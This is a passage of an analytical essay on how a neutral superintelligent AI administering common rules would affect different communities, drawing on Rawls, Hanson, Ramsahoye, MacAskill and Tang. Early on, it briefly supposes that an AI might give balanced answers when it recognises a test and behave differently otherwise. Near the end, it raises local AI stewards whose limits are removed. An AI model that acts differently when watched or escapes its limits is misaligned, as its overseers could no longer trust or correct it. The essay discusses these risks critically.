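Some of these experiments used random assignment, which makes them good evidence that AI suggestions change what people write in the short term. As *Technohybridism* (2026) points out, studies of this kind usually cover single sessions or limited samples. The effects may fade. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* describes experiments in which conversations of three to five rounds changed people's voting intentions, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later. People who consult an AI every day might grow resistant to it, or the small changes might add up.

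Even a small lasting change could matter. In the two-community model, if biased advice raised the share of people leaving the settlement each generation from 10% to 12%, the settlement's long-run share of the population would fall from a third to about 29%. But a score for encouraging language does not measure how many people will leave, and none of these experiments followed anyone long enough to find out.

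The systems in these tests also had no power over the people who used them. A user could ignore the advice or ask another AI, but a community could not do the same with a ruling on its land. Tests of chatbots also cannot establish how a superintelligence would lean. A more capable system might find and correct its own leanings, or it might learn to give balanced answers when it recognised a test and rule differently otherwise.

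## Forecasts of life under a superintelligent rule-keeper

This section assumes that engineers have removed the leanings researchers find in today's chatbots, and that a superintelligent AI administers the common rules with no aim of favouring any community. The four communities would still fare differently than under human officials, because the AI could do things no government can. Some of these abilities would make it easier to equalise the rules' effects, but others would widen the differences.

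### What a superintelligence would change

Human governments enforce most rules loosely. Suppose a raid across the border earns the converting community 100 coins and the fine is 500. If officials catch one raid in ten, the average fine per raid is 50 coins, so raiding is profitable. A rule-keeper that catches 99 in 100 raises the average fine to 495 coins, and raiding stops. The same rule therefore affects the converters much more when it is strictly enforced.

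Loose enforcement can also serve as an unofficial exemption. A human inspector might let the religious settlement skip the compulsory lesson for years to avoid a quarrel, while a superintelligence would notice every missed class. But officials often enforce rules selectively to favour their friends, and strict enforcement everywhere would end that.

Moving between communities could become almost free if the rule-keeper arranged transport, housing and translation for anyone who wanted to leave. Bader notes that when moving is expensive, communities can settle into a stable pattern that is worse for people than another possible one. Outsiders cannot tell whether members stay because they are content or because they cannot afford to leave. If moving were almost free, people's choices would show which communities they prefer, and some communities would lose too many members to survive.

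People would also need their neighbours less. If machines grow the food and nurse the sick, nobody has to stay on good terms with the family next door to get through the winter.

Finally, the rules might last indefinitely. Human constitutions change as judges die and voters change their minds, but an AI could apply the same text in the same way for thousands of years. If a rule reduced the settlement's size by a further 1% each generation, compared with its size without the rule, hardly anyone would notice in a lifetime. After a hundred generations, the settlement would be 37% of the size it would otherwise have reached.

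### What better prediction could equalize

Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impracticable for governments, but a superintelligence might be able to measure its influence on people's beliefs and offset it. It could estimate how many of the settlement's children leave because of the compulsory lesson, and add up the small effects of harbour fees, hospitals and holidays.

Other obstacles would remain even if the rule-keeper could predict a rule's effects. If it forecast that the lesson would lead 300 children to leave, it would still have to choose a baseline and a measure of success. It also could not give the converters a world of believers while leaving the commune alone, and its forecasts would not make it right to stop people from leaving a sect they find dull.

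Forecasts can also change what they predict. If the rule-keeper announces that the settlement will lose half its members, some families will leave early to avoid being the last to go. The rule-keeper could look for a forecast that would stay true after publication, but there may be two. If everyone expects the settlement to last, they will stay and it will last, but it will fail if everyone expects failure and leaves. The rule-keeper would then decide the settlement's future by choosing which forecast to publish. It could keep its forecasts secret, but then nobody could check them.

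Equal effects are even harder to define for ways of life that don't exist yet. Ramsahoye worries that even if everyone liked a blend of all present cultures, it would leave out values that nobody holds now but later cultures might have reached. A rule-keeper might foresee that one land rule would lead to a new faith in two centuries and another would not. The second rule would prevent a conception of the good from arising, even though nobody alive could complain that it hindered them.

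### Choosing between rules that work equally well

Foresight also creates a problem for neutrality of aim. Suppose three versions of the compulsory lesson teach children equally well that they may leave, but the rule-keeper knows how many will leave as a result of each.

| Version of the lesson | Settlement's children who leave | Commune's children who leave |
|---|---|---|
| A talk by former believers | 12% | 4% |
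| A tour of the trading city | 4% | 12% |
| A shorter version of both | 9% | 9% |

A human council might choose the tour because one councillor owned a boat, and find out about the damage twenty years later, but the rule-keeper knows about the damage before it chooses. Since all three versions serve the stated goal equally well, that goal can't explain why the rule-keeper chooses one over another. A sceptic could say that the rule-keeper is really choosing which community will shrink, so its aim can't be neutral.

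Patten separates a state's intentions from the effects it can expect, but he was writing about governments, whose expectations are usually vague. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, offers a way to test whether the distinction still holds when forecasts are precise. The doctrine sometimes permits people to cause harm that they foresee but do not intend. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die, and another kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. The second pilot's plan depends on the civilians' deaths, whereas the first pilot's would still work if they survived.

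By this test, the rule-keeper does not intend the departures, because the lesson would still have achieved its purpose if every child took it and none left. If the rule-keeper instead chose the talk by former believers because a smaller settlement would start fewer disputes over land, the settlement's decline would be part of the plan, even though wanting fewer disputes is a neutral reason.

This justifies having a lesson, but not choosing one version over another. One can test that choice by imagining that the forecasts for the settlement and the commune were swapped. If the rule-keeper would then make the corresponding choice, it is not favouring either community. Tossing a coin passes this test, and so does always choosing the cheapest version or the one with the most equal effects. The rule-keeper fails the test if it chooses the tour because it considers equal sharing a silly way to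 live. A rule-keeper with perfect foresight can therefore still have a neutral aim, as long as the way it breaks ties does not depend on which community is which.

But a neutral aim would be a weaker defence for the rule-keeper than it is for human officials. Most versions of double effect also require people to avoid harm they could easily prevent. If a written guide taught children just as well and led only 3% in each community to leave, a council could say it had not known this, but the rule-keeper would have no excuse for tossing a coin between the talk and the tour. The distinction between aims and effects may also excuse a ruler less readily than a private person, who can often say that other people's communities are not their business, because the rule-keeper is responsible for those communities.

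Ties would matter more as they accumulated. Suppose the rule-keeper settles 100 of them, and each moves 0.1% of the population between the settlement and the city. If every choice favours the city, the settlement loses ten percentage points. If the rule-keeper tosses a fair coin each time, the net change will typically be about one point. Outsiders could use this difference to check its aim, because the coin would favour the city at least 70 times out of 100 with a probability of only about 1 in 25,000. They would also need to see the forecasts and the options that the rule-keeper left off the list. It could toss the coin fairly and still favour the city by listing only options that were good for the city.

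### Open borders and strong cultures

Ramsahoye describes four possible futures for the communities as a whole after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Which one occurs depends on how well each community keeps its culture ("cultural integrity") and how easily people and ideas cross its borders ("membrane permeability").

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cultures** | *Meta-dystopian enclosure*: distinct communities that nobody can leave | *Meta-utopian uplift*: distinct communities with free movement between them |
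| **Weak cultures** | *Cultural collapse*: isolated communities that have lost their identity and cannot form new ones | *Monocultural takeover*: one culture everywhere |

Ramsahoye puts a "clash of civilisations", in which cultures compete for survival and dominance, in the middle of the scheme and hopes for uplift. The scheme builds on the economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall* (2020), in which he asks how a utopia's communities work internally (its garden), deal with outsiders (its wall) and take part in larger-scale government (its world). Hanson thought walls were important, but they were the least popular topic in his Twitter poll.

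The right of exit and the lesson on other communities both make borders more open, so under the common rules takeover is a greater danger than enclosure. But Ramsahoye's scheme places a whole civilisation at one point, while communities under the same rules can develop differently, as neighbouring Amish groups have. With open borders, the religious settlement might stay as distinct as ever while the commune gradually became a suburb of the trading city.

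A community that feared takeover by outside influence could put up what Ramsahoye calls memetic shields, such as AI filters that screen every message from outside. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one subsection of Ramsahoye's article, describes a "symmetry problem" with these shields. They protect the community but also trap its members, suppress dissent and stop people from learning that they might be wrong, while removing them exposes the community to takeover again. Communities might put up shields even if no central authority required it, because unshielded communities would be absorbed first.

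Aggarwal thinks a stable middle course depends on whether defence can be selective, and treats this as an open empirical question. A selective shield might block manipulation but let through the address of the nearest embassy. Building one would be partly an engineering problem, but someone would also have to decide what counts as manipulation. The settlement might count an advertisement showing happy young people in the city as manipulation, and the city might say the same of a sermon about hell. Any definition would depend, as a ban on brainwashing does, on a contested view of how people ought to form their beliefs.

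Ramsahoye's own goal is not neutral either. Ramsahoye regards "perpetual pluralism", in which different cultures persist without moral progress, as a lesser moral catastrophe, and hopes that reflection will eventually leave only the most morally advanced communities. Ramsahoye also says that if ideas are easier to spread than to resist, the system must exclude or even eliminate expansionist cultures. A rule-keeper with these goals would have to judge which conceptions of the good were better.

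### Hanson on a single world culture

Hanson thinks the world has already lost most of its cultural variety. In Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he estimates that there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures in 1700, each with about a thousand people. Nation-building reduced them to one or two hundred, and in the last century the world's elites have formed something close to a single culture. Differences in food, clothing and holidays survive, but he thinks they matter little compared with differences in marriage, work and how many children people have.

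Hanson worries about this because some features of a culture can change only if everyone changes them together. A village can't try out a new marriage law one household at a time, for example. Such features improve mainly when cultures with bad versions of them shrink and others grow, which requires many cultures and consequences for failure. In 1700, a village with harmful customs might starve or be absorbed by its neighbours, but rich, peaceful societies can keep them for generations. Hanson thinks differences in birth rates are one of the few strong pressures left.

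A rule-keeper could restore some of the lost cultural variety by giving land to new communities. But it would also prevent the wars and famines that used to eliminate failing cultures, and everyone would live under the same common rules. If Hanson is right, a mistake in those rules would be especially dangerous, because no rival system would exist to reveal it.

It is less clear whether a single culture would be a loss. On Bader's reading of Nozick, variety matters only because people want different things, so if everyone came to want the same life, one uniform community would suit them best. That would not comfort the settlement's elders if their grandchildren came to want a different life from theirs.

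### A forecast by what each way of life needs

A community's prospects under a neutral rule-keeper would probably depend more on whether its way of life relies on something the rule-keeper removes than on whether it is religious or secular, old or new. The table compares a century under the four common rules, without offsets, with a century under human officials and roughly today's costs of moving. Nobody has data on such a rule-keeper, so the probability given for each forecast is a rough judgement based on the mechanisms involved and the history of existing communities.

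| What the way of life depends on | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive exit | Fewer followers | 85% |
| Ignorance of alternatives | Fewer followers | 70% |
| Needing one's neighbours | Fewer followers | 65% |
| Being the final authority on earth | Harder to live by | 90% |
| Armed honour | Harder to live by | 80% |
| Converting everyone | Goal not reached | 95% |
| A minimum size | Fewer followers | 55% |
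| Voluntary commitment | More followers | 75% |
| Practices that people can take anywhere | Easier to live by | 70% |
| Persuasion | More followers | 60% |
| Large families and high retention | Larger share of the population | 75% |

Communities that keep members by making it expensive to leave are the clearest losers. The kibbutz kept many of its engineers partly because leavers had to give up their share of the property, and a rule-keeper that gave every leaver a house would remove that reason to stay. The strongest objection to this forecast is that people might no longer have a reason to leave. If machines perform surgery for free, the trading city can't offer the commune's surgeon a higher wage, and equal sharing might become easier than ever. Shunning would also still keep some people from leaving.

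Communities will find it hard to keep their members ignorant of other ways of life when every child must learn that other communities exist. However, the Amish of Geauga County left their community less often while more of them took jobs alongside outsiders, so knowing about another life does not always make it attractive. Adults might also ask for AI filters to block out the outside world, and a rule-keeper that respects people's choices would find it hard to refuse.

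People who need their neighbours have a practical reason to forgive them. A village that harvests together may have little left to do together once machines do the harvesting. Some villages would keep doing the work for its own sake. But they would have to keep choosing it, and a custom is easier to lose when anyone can drop it without going hungry. Communities with another reason to work together, such as a religious duty, would probably keep the custom longer.

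A king or council that claims to answer to nobody on earth can't be right about that while a rule-keeper can overrule it. This loss of final authority follows almost by definition, which is why its probability is so high. Still, communities with grand claims have often lived under empires by accepting the emperor as a fact of life. A religious settlement could obey God's law wherever the common rules left it free to, and believe that God permits the rule-keeper. Such communities may therefore keep their members even though they lose part of what they believe in.

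Reliable peace would weaken traditions of armed honour. A clan that avenges every insult also protects its cattle, because thieves fear its revenge. Once a rule-keeper returns every stolen cow, revenge has no practical use, and it is also illegal if the thief lives across the border. Members could still fight one another at home if they all agreed, and duels or mock wars might keep some of the old virtues alive. But a mock war would be a poor substitute for people who think courage is real only when they are defending their homes.

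To convert everyone, the converting community would have to persuade every person in every other community, because it can't force anyone to accept the faith. The strongest case that it could succeed involves a technology that persuades far better than any human preacher. Ramsahoye imagines propaganda that exploits each listener's particular weaknesses, and ideas that spread like viruses until only one culture is left. A rule-keeper that allowed such methods might let the converters succeed. If it forbade these methods, the converters could still grow a great deal and would fail only in their aim of converting everyone.

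Some communities fail when they become too small for their members to find teachers and marriage partners. For example, a community of 500 people that needs at least 300 and shrinks by 5% each generation will fall below that number in ten generations. If easier exit raises the loss to 10%, it will take five. But easier movement would also bring people together. A way of life that appeals to one person in a million would appeal to about 8,000 people worldwide, enough for a small town if they can find one another. An AI could also teach a rare language to children who have few people to speak it with. These effects might well outweigh the losses, so the forecast is only slightly more likely than not to be right.

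### Ways of life that would probably gain

Communities whose members would stay by choice have the least to fear from free exit, and would attract people who are now stuck elsewhere. But people can rely less on each other's commitments when anyone can drop them without penalty. Voluntary communities might do best if they were easy to leave but asked a lot of their members, as the longer-lasting religious communes did.

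Practices that people can take anywhere would also become easier to follow. A faith that needs only a book and a quiet room survives a move to the trading city better than one that needs a particular hill. But followers of the portable faith may scatter, marry outsiders and raise children who know nobody else who prays, while a faith tied to one hill at least keeps its members together.

Missionaries who rely on persuasion would gain safe access to listeners and better tools for reaching them, unless the rule-keeper treated preaching as an unwanted broadcast, as UniGov does. Their rivals would have the same tools, so a young convert could soon hear an equally good argument for leaving. The tools might therefore give neither side an advantage. The forecast of growth assumes that communities that try to attract people will still do somewhat better than those that don't.

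The argument about large families comes mostly from Hanson. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, he predicts that if birth rates stay low elsewhere, the future may belong to groups that have many children and are insular enough to keep them. Hanson told Ivan that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) double in number every twenty years and could dominate the world in a couple of centuries. He likes both groups but fears the loss of open inquiry, which he values most in his own culture.

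If the Amish doubled every 20 years, their population would grow from 421,200 to about 431 million in 200 years, far fewer than the world's present population. At that rate, they could match everyone else by then only if the rest of the world shrank. *The Insular Fertile Future* also considers a world population that halves every two generations, or about every 50 years. Eight billion people would then become 500 million after 200 years, making the two groups almost equal. If the Amish doubled only every 28 years, as their growth over the last year suggests, there would be about 60 million of them by then, and they would need about another 50 years to catch up.

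*Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* reports that the Amish grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, doubling every 16 years even though many members left. This supports Hanson's view that a community can grow quickly without stopping its members from leaving.

The blog post *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* gives a blunter explanation of high birth rates, which is that women are kept at home and poorly educated. If this is the whole explanation, large families depend on women having few alternatives, and the compulsory lesson would make such families less common. The Amish evidence doesn't settle whether it would, because the Amish have grown while exempt from high school. Dividing the land only once would also limit the settlement's growth.

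Hanson also expects the dominant culture may try to repress groups that outgrow it. A rule-keeper with a neutral aim would prevent this, which is one reason to think these groups would do better under it than under human officials. Hanson would prefer to encourage new subcultures that keep most of the dominant culture but experiment with marriage and parenting. For example, people from the trading city could found a second city that kept open markets and free inquiry but made it much easier to raise five children.

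### Rules that may last indefinitely

If one community might eventually hold most of the population, it matters who can change the common rules. With one vote per person, a settlement that grew to 63% of the population, as in the two-community model, could rewrite the rules. With one vote per community, the trading city could split into ten towns and outvote everyone. If nobody could change the rules, later generations would have to live under the choices of the people who wrote them.

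In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests aiming for a society that is on track for an excellent future without deciding what that future is. He compares this to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career. He thinks past utopias show that people are bad at judging what a perfect society would be like, and that solving urgent problems one at a time would give too little guidance as superintelligence arrives. A viatopia would keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time.

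MacAskill adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are useful whatever else a person wants, to whole societies. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, gains from trade and a low risk of catastrophe. Nagel's complaint about Rawls applies here too. The trading city could use everything on the list, while the settlement might think wealth and trade make a holy life harder. The settlement might also see encouragement to reflect on its values as an attack on them, since it believes God has already provided the answer.

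Two of MacAskill's conditions also conflict when applied to common rules. He wants to keep options open, but also wants viatopian structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. A permanent right of exit gives each person more options but takes away a society's option to abolish that right. The most defensible compromise may be to make the right of exit very hard to change and to review other rules, such as how land is divided, every generation. This would still favour people who think leaving is an individual's decision, but it would let later generations correct more of their founders' mistakes.

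### Many local stewards instead of one rule-keeper

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister from 2016 to 2024, would avoid a single rule-keeper. Tang compares the ideal AI to a kami, a spirit in the Japanese Shinto tradition that may belong to one river or forest. A river's kami looks after the river and has no ambition to run the forest. In Tang's proposal, each community would have an AI steward with limited resources, an expiry date and no authority to expand without fresh democratic approval. Where their responsibilities overlapped, the stewards would cooperate under shared rules.

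Tang argues that people lose the ability to govern themselves if an AI makes all their decisions, even if it decides well, just as they would not get fitter by sending robots to the gym. Tang also draws on Taiwan's experience with Polis, an online tool that highlights proposals that people on different sides support. The government used it in 2015 to work out rules for Uber. This shows that software can help people in one democracy reach agreement, but a dispute over taxis is much easier to resolve than one over whether everyone must accept the same religion.

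With local stewards, the settlement's steward could teach the lesson on other communities in terms the parents there accepted, and a mistake in one community would not be repeated in all of them. But communities with capable, loyal stewards could also build better shields, so more people might never learn how to leave their community.

Critics object that AIs without limits would outgrow AIs that have them. Tang replies that this depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and wants to develop technology that favours defence. Yudkowsky's worry about a single aggressor also applies. If the converting community removed the limits on its steward, the other communities would have to notice and stop it together. They would need to agree beforehand on what counted as a breach and on who would act as rule-keeper when one occurred.
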